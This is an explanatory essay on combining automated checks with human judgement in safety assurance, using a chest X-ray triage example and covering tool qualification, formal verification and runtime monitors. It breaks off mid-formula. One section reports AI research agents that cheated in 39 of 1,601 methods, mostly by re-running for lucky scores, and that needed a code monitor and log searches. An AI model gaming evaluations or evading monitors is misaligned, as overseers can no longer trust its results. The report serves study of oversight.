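# Combining automated checks and human judgement in safety assurance

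## What safety assurance is and where automation enters it

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers do this for aircraft, nuclear plants, railways and medical software, and more recently for large AI models. In many of these fields, the main product is an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing later adopted them after disasters of their own (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). In these industries, the regulator sets a goal, and the people who build and run the system must argue that they have met it.

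The developer builds the system and usually writes the safety case. An assessor judges whether the evidence and argument support the safety claim, and an independent assessor does so from outside the team that built the system. Someone then decides whether to put the system into use and accept the remaining risk. For health software in England, two national standards divide this work. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that the manufacturer writes a hazard log (a register of the ways the product could harm a patient) and a clinical safety case report, and the hospital then assesses the product in its own setting. A clinical safety officer takes part in the review and sign-off but works for the manufacturer or the hospital, so this is not independent assessment in the strict sense. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*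 acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address artificial intelligence.

### Why testing alone falls short

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) show why testing alone often cannot establish that a system is safe enough. All the airliners of one type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in total, and regulators want no catastrophic failure in any of them, which requires a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower. If engineers test a system for *n* hours without failure and know nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is only about even. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would need about 10⁹ hours of tests, or around 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

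An assurance case changes this calculation by giving engineers grounds for confidence beyond the test hours. If a good case makes them 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them forecast about 10*n* more hours without failure after *n* failure-free hours. The first year of service, with few aircraft flying, might require confidence over only 10⁵ hours, so 10⁴ hours of failure-free tests would be enough. Experience from that year then supports the forecast for the next. The weak spot is the 95%, a human judgement about the quality of the design and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning can apply to machine-learning components, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough.

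Many systems can tolerate failure rates far above 10⁻⁹. About a thousand known cases are enough to estimate how often an image classifier misses a tumour. But that estimate applies only to one version of the classifier and one set of images, and it doesn't cover what happens after the classifier flags an image. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that safety cases for the most capable AI models rely too heavily on a developer's failure to find problems at release. In their view, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many.

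Assurance cases are widely used, but how much they improve safety is not settled. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, acknowledge critics' complaint that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and say that industries adopt them on face validity. They also warn that a case can become a bureaucratic exercise, a danger revealed by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod.

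### Claims, argument, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that could be true or false. Evidence is an observation, a measurement, a test result or a review. The argument connects evidence to claims in steps, with sub-claims supporting the claims above them, up to a single top claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false.

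Assurance 2.0 is a stricter form of the assurance case. It calls for steps in which the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the parent claim, whereas in ordinary cases they often only suggest it. This usually takes an additional "side-claim", for instance that the list of hazards is complete, which needs its own support. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), a two-page summary, also separates what a piece of evidence is from what it means. For example, "The tests reached this much of the code and found no faults" is a measured claim. Inferring the useful claim, "The program contains no unreachable code", from it needs a justification.

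Evidence should also discriminate between a claim *c* and its negation. One measure of the weight of evidence *e* is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)].

Suppose a clean test report would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. The weight is then 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. If the report would appear with probability 0.9 either way, the weight is zero, however long the report is. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into the formula. They want assessors to ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in its favour.

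Whoever writes the safety case must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk before a "sentencing statement" can justify the decision to deploy. The case must also be strong enough that no credible new information would change the verdict, which is hard to achieve for a system that keeps changing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a sketched argument that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and finds defeaters that show the argument is incomplete.

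### A running example: chest X-rays in a queue

In an imaginary hospital network, family doctors (GPs) refer patients for chest X-rays, and a machine-learning model moves suspicious images to the front of the reporting queue. A radiologist or a specialist radiographer still reads every image. The supplier retrains the model every quarter. Such technology is already common. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), half of England's NHS trusts have AI tools for X-rays, and the rest should have them by 2029.

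In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product on X-rays from Greater Manchester, 1,282 from patients with confirmed lung cancer and 13,802 from consecutive GP referrals. They ran it on the referrals in "shadow mode", so no clinician saw its output. The product can detect 124 findings, and the hospitals must choose which of them move an image up the queue.�Using 18 findings caught 90.8% of the cancers and flagged 10.8% of the GP referrals. With 41 findings, the figures rose to 97.3% and 37.9%. A group of clinicians considered these figures and the workload, and chose 32 findings, which caught 95.9% of the cancers and flagged 21.6% of the referrals.

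A miss is a real problem that goes unreported, and a false alarm is a report of a problem that doesn't exist. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a check or reviewer catches. With the clinicians' choice, the product missed 53 of the 1,282 cancers, for a sensitivity of 95.87%. It raised 2,987 flags among the 13,802 referrals. Assuming that 1% of these referrals showed cancer, the researchers estimated that 132 of the flags were for cancers and 2,855 were false alarms, and that six cancers went unflagged.

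The same terms apply to assurance work. An assessor who overlooks a gap in the argument has made a miss. An automated check is any test, analysis or monitor that returns a result without a person judging the individual case, and it makes a miss when it passes a faulty version of the model.

What should the network claim? *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim name, among other things, the system and model versions, the operating setting and the criteria for acceptable risk. The stated use can be very narrow. The US device regulator, the FDA, lists one chest X-ray triage product for adult images and two findings only, fluid around the lung and air outside it. The network's top claim might read:

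> While version 7 of the model sorts adult chest X-rays from GP referrals at the network's hospitals, and a person reads every image, no more than 5% of the X-rays that show lung cancer wait longer than five days for a report.

| Sub-claim | Evidence from tools | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 flags at least 95% of the X-rays that show lung cancer | Test run of version 7 on stored X-rays from patients with confirmed cancer | Radiologists' verdicts on which stored X-rays show an abnormality; clinicians' choice of findings that raise a flag |
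| Every flagged X-ray gets a report within five days | Queue timestamps; simulation of a week with many false alarms | Staffing plan, with the department head's agreement |
| The model version, scanners and patients in live use match those in the tests | Version log; monitor on the share of X-rays flagged | Clinical safety officer's review of each quarterly retraining |

If the three sub-claims hold, the top claim follows by arithmetic. At most 5% of the cancers go unflagged, so the limit is still met even if every one of those waits too long. No tool can supply the 5% or the five days, because people have to decide how much delay is acceptable.

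If we borrow the Manchester figures as evidence for this case, three defeaters appear. The confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 94.77% to 96.97%, so the true value could be just under the 95% in the first sub-claim. The test set also includes only cancers for which the original report described an abnormality, so the score can't show how the model handles cancers that radiologists miss. Finally, version 8 arrives in three months, and the tests of version 7 will be evidence for version 8 only to the extent that retraining leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged.

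In a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) switched AI sorting of X-rays on or off by the day and analysed 93,326 X-rays, as reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Sorting cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34.1, but the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. The median time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with sorting and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suspect that the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the faster reports. The AI's findings were available in both arms, so the trial tested only the sorting, not whether the tool helps radiologists in other ways.

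If a network had chosen "patients with lung cancer get their diagnosis sooner" as its top claim, its sub-claim about reporting speed would have been true, but the top claim would have had no support on this evidence. The argument lacked a side-claim that a faster report brings an earlier scan. The US regulation on triage software, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, gives faster review as its example of triage effectiveness, which is evidence for the sub-claim.

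### Where software enters

The X-ray model is the system being assessed. The software around it shares the work of assurance with people, and enters that work in three places.

Automation produces evidence by running tests, analysing code, or searching a mathematical model of a system for forbidden behaviour. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) searched a model of a robot that patrols a nuclear store and must stop when radiation passes a set level. Their model checkers examine every state that the modelled robot can reach, which no set of trial runs could do. People still have to write the model and the properties to check, and a proof about the model applies to the robot only as far as the two agree. Rules on tool acceptance govern when a tool's output can be used without a person checking it.

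Software also drafts and reviews the argument. In the same project, a plug-in rewrites parts of the argument diagram whenever the results from one of the model checkers change. Language models can handle a wider range of tasks. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, surveys studies in which they drafted fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it) and other hazard analyses, and judges them useful but inconsistent. In a 2025 talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield calls the safety case a mixed machine and human artefact and asks what it is for. A tool that writes the case faster is a clear gain if the purpose is to produce the document, but if engineers come to understand the system by struggling to write the case, the tool may deprive them of that understanding.

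Automation can enter last while the system is in use, when evidence for the safety case can come from a runtime monitor, which is software that watches the system and reports when a stated condition fails. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose tying such monitors to individual claims, so that a claim reopens for review when confidence in it drops below, say, 0.95. They have built only the design-time stage of their framework, so the monitoring is still a plan. In the X-ray network, a new scanner might push the share of flagged images from 22% to 35% in a week, and the monitor would reopen the third sub-claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification from a single snapshot before release is poorly suited to systems of this kind. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that changes may come too fast for people to maintain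 the case by hand.

"Mixed-automation assurance" is a convenient label for assurance in which software does some tasks and people do others. It is not the name of an established standard, and the work it covers goes by several names. Continuous assurance, as Abeywickrama and colleagues use the term, spans design, operation and later updates. Dynamic assurance cases, an idea that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits to Denney and colleagues, keep the argument up to date throughout the system's life.

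Research on human-machine teaming in safety engineering examines how well a person and a tool do together, and researchers disagree about this. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% would together miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3), which holds only if the two miss hazards independently. Siddique argues that an engineer who starts from the AI's analysis tends to look where the AI looked. If the AI caught only hazards that the person would have caught anyway, the pair would miss 20%, the same as the person alone, and more if reading the AI's list made the person search less.

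## Which assurance tasks can be given to a tool

Before anyone can measure how well a person and a tool work together, someone has to decide what the tool will do. Researchers still describe this choice using the scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides the work of an automated system into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

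In the X-ray network, counting the images the model flags each day is information acquisition, and comparing the count with the expected share is information analysis. Deciding whether to withdraw the model is decision selection, and switching it off is action implementation. A hospital could automate the counting, the comparison and the shutdown, and leave the decision to its clinical safety officer.

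Automation changes the work that remains for people as well as removing some of it. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed division of work between people and automation first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the tool's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The scheme gives engineers a vocabulary, but it doesn't tell them where to set the levels for a safety case. For six common assurance tasks, a reasonable starting point would be:

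| Task | Main type of function | What exposes a wrong answer | What a tool can take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Information analysis | Reading exposes a false hazard; perhaps only an accident exposes a missing one | Suggestions, beside a person's own list |
| Test generation | Information analysis | Running the tests exposes broken ones; coverage figures expose some gaps | Most of the drafting |
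| Test running | Action implementation and information acquisition | A repeat run, or a deliberately faulty version that ought to fail | Nearly all of it |
| Evidence tracing | Information acquisition | Opening the cited file | Nearly all of it, with spot checks |
| Argument review | Information analysis | Rereading a step exposes a false objection; an overlooked gap leaves no trace | Pointing to possible gaps |
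| Risk acceptance | Decision selection | No outside fact settles how much risk is acceptable | Setting out the figures, but not the decision |

### Recognising a wrong answer

A task suits a tool when someone can easily recognise a wrong answer. If a tracing tool links a claim about version 7 to a test report for version 6, anyone who opens the report will see the mistake. Errors in hazard identification are harder to recognise. Siddique cites an evaluation of four language models on a standard hazard analysis for process plants, in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. An engineer can remove the invalid scenarios by reading through the list, but can't find the hazards the model missed that way, because they aren't on it.

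Siddique gives two further reasons why hazard analysis has no answer key. Severity depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Experts also disagree for good reasons, and five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system.

Errors are often easy to recognise only with information from outside the document. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. An invented reference can look the same on the page as a real one, so telling them apart takes a literature search. Checking references therefore suits a tool that can search the literature, but not a tool or person that can't.

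A tool can reduce the work of checking by indicating where reviewers should look. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates how much of an AI tool's output people in a regulated firm must review to keep errors within a set tolerance. They had to review everything from a plain tool that gave no sign of its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49%, and errors on new data stayed within the tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also verify its own work cut the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and pushed errors above the tolerance. The extra engineering did not detectably improve accuracy, so the reduction in review came from letting reviewers skip some answers rather than from better answers.

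*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a similar division of work for checking European Train Control System data. A language model may draft formal rules from the written requirements, and a solver then checks whether the data satisfy each rule. A person reviews every drafted rule, because a rule can be looser or stricter than the clause it came from and the solver would still apply it. A person also reviews each of the solver's results before any engineering action follows.

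### A favourable case: automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes a task that suits tools unusually well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated opinion) and obeying instructions hidden in data. Public benchmarks already measure such failures, so the researchers could tell from a score whether a fix worked, without having to judge the agents' reasoning.

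Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

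(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

For example, training that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator took the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark at or below its baseline.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods, and the best agent method outscored the best human proposal each time. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

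People still made the scores meaningful by choosing the failures and inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark. The agents also needed monitoring, since a later search of their logs found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score. None of the cheating produced a reported result. But Claude carried out this search too, and the count leaves out any cheating it missed.

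The check on the models' general abilities was weak because it rejected a method only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. For all ten failures, the reported methods lowered the score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and every method passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but can't certify that abilities are unchanged. An assurance case could therefore claim that a method passed the capability check, but not that it leaves general abilities intact.

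The result may not carry over to failures that no benchmark measures, or to research whose quality people struggle to judge.

### Rules for leaving output unchecked

Engineers had to decide when to trust a tool's output long before language models existed. Tool qualification means showing that a software tool can be trusted for a stated task when nobody checks its output. In aviation, the main documents are DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330, which covers tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises them as an acceptable way to comply with the agency's rules, though not the only one.

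A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, an industry user group. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013) says that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage tools, which can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. The committee required a tool to be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

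The amount of evidence depends on the harm that a tool error could do. A generator that turns diagrams into code could put an error into the aircraft's software. A program that compares code with a coding standard can only overlook an error. The rules are stricter for a tool of this second sort if the developer also uses its result to justify skipping some other check, because that removes a filter that might have caught the error. The software's own level, from A (most critical) to D, then determines the tool qualification level, or TQL:

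| What a tool error could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Overlook an error, where the tool also replaces another check | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Overlook an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, compared with 14 for a TQL-5 tool. Most tools are TQL-5, and none of their objectives requires evidence of how the developer built the tool. A compiler usually needs no qualification, because engineers test the software it produces. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that if a tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build or verify it also need qualification, unless someone verifies their output.

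For road vehicles, Part 8 of ISO 26262 combines two judgements. Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* explains that TI1 applies where engineers can argue that this is impossible, and TI2 everywhere else. Tool error detection (TD) is the confidence that something in the process will prevent or catch the malfunction: high for TD1, medium for TD2, and anything less for TD3. The software company itemis sets out how the two give a tool confidence level, or TCL:

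| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) requires no qualification, and TCL3 requires the most rigorous qualification. The name is confusing because "confidence" can be read in two ways. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel.*, describes it as low. Bagnara means the confidence required in the tool itself, which is easier to apply because little is required where the rest of the process will catch the tool's errors. Siemens also stresses that the level depends on how a project uses the tool, so a vendor can't sell a tool that has "achieved" a TCL.

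In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analyse a compiler in a chain of testing tools. It compiles both the product and a small test program that runs the product and records the results. A compiler error could introduce a fault into the product, so the tool impact is TI2. But the tests compare the product's outputs with reference values and would very likely reveal the fault, so the error detection rating is TD1 and the tool confidence level is TCL1.

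An error in the compiled test program is more dangerous, because it could let a faulty product pass. The impact is again TI2, and if nothing else in the chain would catch the error, detection is TD3 and the result is TCL3. A tool's level is the worst among its possible errors, so the compiler is at TCL3. The engineers can qualify it or add a check. If they repeat the tests with an independently developed compiler before release, a discrepancy should expose the error, and they could argue for TD1 and TCL1. This argument fails if the error is in a commercial parser that both compilers use.

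In a real chain of 37 automotive tools, Slotosch and colleagues found 11 that needed qualification, and extra checks reduced the number to one. Most of the team worked for a company that makes software for this kind of analysis. Some of the new checks were simple, such as having someone inspect a log file. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) warns that a record of human acceptance doesn't establish that the accepted item is correct. If a company rates a log inspection TD1, it is claiming high confidence that the person reading the log will catch the tool's errors, and that claim needs evidence. DO-178C doesn't give partial credit for such checks. A tool needs qualification at its full level unless someone verifies its output.

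These rules are hard to apply to a language model for two reasons. First, Siemens warns that a qualification doesn't automatically cover later versions of a tool, and suppliers update language models often. A team can fix the version and settings to make the output repeatable, but as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points out, repeatable output may still be wrong. Second, teams often qualify a tool by testing it on known cases, as the engineers did for a verification tool in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021). A team could test a model this way if it checks whether every claim cites an existing file, but this would be hard for a model that looks for missing hazards, because nobody has a full list of the hazards it should find.

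### The effect on the reader

Siddique objects that tool qualification tests whether a tool's output is correct, but not how it affects the reader. A hazard list can be accurate in every line and still narrow an engineer's search for hazards, yet by the usual definitions the tool that wrote it has not malfunctioned. DO-178C widens this gap by exempting tools whose output is verified. A language model needs no qualification if an engineer reviews everything it writes, even though the model can influence the engineer during that review.

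Siddique therefore proposes to qualify the whole workflow, which includes the tool, the people, the order in which they work and the time they have. An assessor would ask who did the first analysis, how well the AI performs on comparable tasks, and how many of the listed failures came from the AI with only light editing. The assessor can't get these answers from the finished document, because a table that engineers thought through can look identical to one they merely accepted.

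The objection is right that a tool can meet its specification and still make the final analysis worse, and that the order in which the person and the machine work may determine whether it does. But the size of this effect in safety engineering is unknown. Siddique's figures are illustrative, and there is no standard method for measuring it. An assessor could require records of a workflow today, but would have no criterion for passing or failing them.

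ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, an international specification for AI-based systems, was still a committee draft in 2026. Its Annex C covers AI-based software tools. According to Siddique, the annex treats AI output as correct or incorrect and considers whether people can catch the errors. Siddique also says it assumes that the AI drafts and a person reviews, and doesn't distinguish this from other arrangements. This approach resembles the error-detection judgement in ISO 26262 and would leave the objection unanswered. However, Siddique is a critic of the draft, and the committee can still change it.

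### Can human judgement drop out altogether?

Li and colleagues argue that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. Their argument starts with a monitor that reads a system's complete internal record to check whether the system has departed from its goal. If two possible runs leave identical records but only one departs from the goal, the monitor will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

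The X-ray model has this problem because two patients can have images that look the same although only one has an early cancer. A monitor that receives only the images and the flags can't determine how many cancers the model has missed, but later scan results can show this. Li and colleagues use "anchor" for a point where such outside information, or a standard that people have authorised, enters the system.

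They also work out how far apart checks can be on a long task. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least *p*, given that all earlier units were correct, then *L* units in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. To keep this figure at or above a target *τ*, the longest stretch between checks is

L* = ⌊ln *τ* / ln *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, a tool can complete 13 units between checks. Raising *p* to 0.99 allows 68, but raising the target to 0.9 while *p* stays at 0.95 allows only two. The result is only as good as the estimate of *p*, which someone has to validate for each deployment. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, whatever the formula gives.

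On this account, people can delegate a check to a tool once better instruments, a clearer goal or a narrower setting supplies the missing information. Work that a machine can verify completely, such as proof checking, may need almost no outside checks while it runs, provided people have reviewed the specification. People or institutions still set and revise the goal. They also give the final sign-off where the rules require an answerable person, as they may for medical decisions or the release of safety-critical engineering.

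The result about monitors is valid, almost trivially, because the same monitor gives the same output for the same input. It shows that outside information is needed, but not that a person must supply it. Li and colleagues accept that a database or a sensor may do so, and a person who saw only the internal record would do no better than the monitor. Their conclusion about human judgement depends on the separate premise that only people or institutions have the authority to set the purposes of a system that serves them. That premise is reasonable for risk acceptance, such as setting the X-ray network's limits of 5% and five days, but it doesn't imply that people must do any particular checking task.

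The automation collapse argument concerns AI systems that do safety research. Suppose an AI invents a method for producing safe models, and people accept it because it passes experiments they designed, without checking the AI's reasoning. They then need an argument that a method which passes is safe, even though the AI was searching for methods that pass. That argument has to cover the whole process, including the AI researcher, the limits on it and the experiments. Because people designed this process, it needs the same kind of safety case as a method they wrote themselves, so automating the research in this way is still a form of human-written safety work.

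Proponents of the argument don't oppose delegation. They accept that such a process might speed up research a great deal, but they want its safety case before the work begins. They also recommend looking for a simpler process with more human-designed parts, since an argument that works for the elaborate process may also work for the simpler one. People can avoid the collapse by checking the AI's reasoning as well as its results, but this may be hard, and they would have to settle in advance what evidence to accept and who will judge it. The argument doesn't cover AI systems that people trust to tell when their own answers are right.

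Its central step holds, because test results support a safety claim only through some argument that connects the two. The work needed to make that connection varies a lot. For the automated alignment researchers, unseen benchmarks and isolated test data provided much of the connection, and one set of safeguards served for 1,601 methods. Tool qualification saves work in a similar way, because people examine the tool once so that they don't have to examine everything it produces. The argument is strongest for failures that no benchmark measures, where the connection is much harder to make.

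An AI could draft the connecting argument, and people could accept or reject it. They would then need reason to believe that they can tell a good argument of this kind from a bad one, even though an AI may produce arguments unlike any they have judged before.

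## Automated tests, analysers and monitors, and how they fail

The writer of a safety case argument needs to know what each passed check establishes. Bloomfield and Rushby separate validation from verification. Validation shows that the requirements, if met, would make the system safe in its surroundings. Verification shows that the specification meets the requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that anything left over, such as unused functions in a mathematics library, does no harm. Automated checks mostly do verification, which can in principle be perfectly accurate, unlike validation.

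| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite or model evaluation | Inputs and a rule for scoring outputs | A score or a list of failures | The system did this well on these inputs | Other inputs |
| Static analysis | Program code, without running it | Warnings about particular lines | At best, no run contains certain kinds of error | Whether the program does the right thing |
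| Formal verification | A mathematical model and a property | A proof, a counterexample or a probability | The property holds for the model | Whether the model fits the system and the property fits the need |
| Runtime monitor | Live data and a condition | An alert or silence | The condition has held so far | The future, and harms that the condition doesn't cover |

### Test suites and model evaluations

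A test suite runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Language model evaluations work the same way, although a scoring rule often replaces the expected answer.

A single test result supports only a narrow claim. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each result as a record that software can read. In Zhao's example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public image set, while an attack program alters the pictures within a fixed limit. The record lists the metric, value, data and type of model, and a digital fingerprint ties it to one model file. It supports no claim about other photographs or larger alterations. Engineers can extend the score statistically to similar inputs if they draw the test inputs at random from real use, but many test sets come from whatever data was available.

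### Static analysis

A static analyser examines a program without running it. Some only check code against a coding standard. Others track the values each variable could take and warn where one would cause an error.

Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 10, and a program computes *d* = *x* − *x* + 1 and then divides by *d*. The true value of *d* is always 1. An analyser that tracks only ranges will calculate that *x* − *x* could be anything from −10 to 10, so *d* could be anything from −9 to 11, and will warn of a possible division by zero. The analyser's range includes every value *d* can take, along with some it can't, so it can raise false alarms like this one but never misses a division by zero. Engineers call such an analyser "sound". Many tools give up soundness to reduce false alarms, so a program can still contain errors when one of these tools reports none.

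Even a sound analyser covers only certain kinds of error. In the X-ray network, the code that loads the images could be free of those errors and still attach an image to the wrong patient. Static analysis also helps little with the X-ray model itself, because its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from code that someone wrote.

### Formal verification

Abeywickrama and colleagues used two formal methods on their nuclear inspection robot, which measures radiation at four points in a store. Software called the safety wrapper sits between the commands and the motors. If the dose passes a first threshold, the wrapper switches from Patrol to Caution mode and slows the robot. If the dose passes a second threshold, the wrapper switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, and the robot stops and waits for people to collect it. In both Caution and Emergency Retrieval, the wrapper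 ignores the operator's commands so that nobody can override it and put the robot in danger.

The team first modelled the wrapper in RoboChart, a language for describing robots as state machines. They then used FDR4, a model checker, which checks whether a property holds or not. The check covered 209 states and 415 transitions, and showed that the wrapper is deterministic and cannot reach a state with no next step. If a property fails, FDR4 returns the sequence of events that led to the failure, which helps engineers find the cause.

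Another property requires the right speed command after each green, amber or red radiation reading. The team wrote it as a check on "traces", or sequences of events, which rules out wrong events but doesn't require the right ones to happen. A wrapper that froze after every reading would therefore pass, so the separate check for getting stuck is also needed.

The second tool, PRISM, can calculate the chance that a mission succeeds, or the expected number of exposures to high radiation. It uses a model in which the team assigned probabilities to events such as radiation spikes and straying into a forbidden zone. If those probabilities are wrong, the results can be wrong even when the calculation is correct. For example, if each of four moves carries a 1% risk of straying, and we ignore other ways for the mission to end, the risk for the whole mission is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If the true risk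 per move is 2%, the risk for the whole mission is 7.8%. Combining the results from FDR4 and PRISM also assumes that the two models describe the same robot.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system as it runs in its real surroundings, where the assumptions behind a proof may fail. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to use some of their monitors to check assumptions about sensor data and the control loop.

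A monitor's usefulness depends on how quickly failures become visible. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, cars and defence. They conclude that monitoring outcomes works well when feedback is fast, and poorly when failures are silent or a single bad output could be catastrophic. One consultant described a $5 million underwater vehicle that went off course after its third obstacle in a controlled trial and triggered its kill switch. Engineers had extended its autonomy without repeating the earlier tests. A missed cancer, by contrast, may come to light only months later, when the patient has a scan for another reason.

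A tighter condition catches more problems but also produces more alerts, which someone has to handle.

### Gaps in coverage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuning made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The scores may well have been accurate for the benchmark questions, which presumably included too few of the conversations in which warmth does harm. In a second study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

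More tests of the same kind don't close such a gap. Adding a thousand X-rays, chosen the same way, to the Manchester set would narrow the confidence interval around the sensitivity but would still provide no information about the cancers that radiologists overlook.

### A wrong specification, checked correctly

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the writing of requirements, and especially of assumptions about the surroundings, as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of building a system. The robot study contains a small example. Its authors describe one PRISM property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is

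P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

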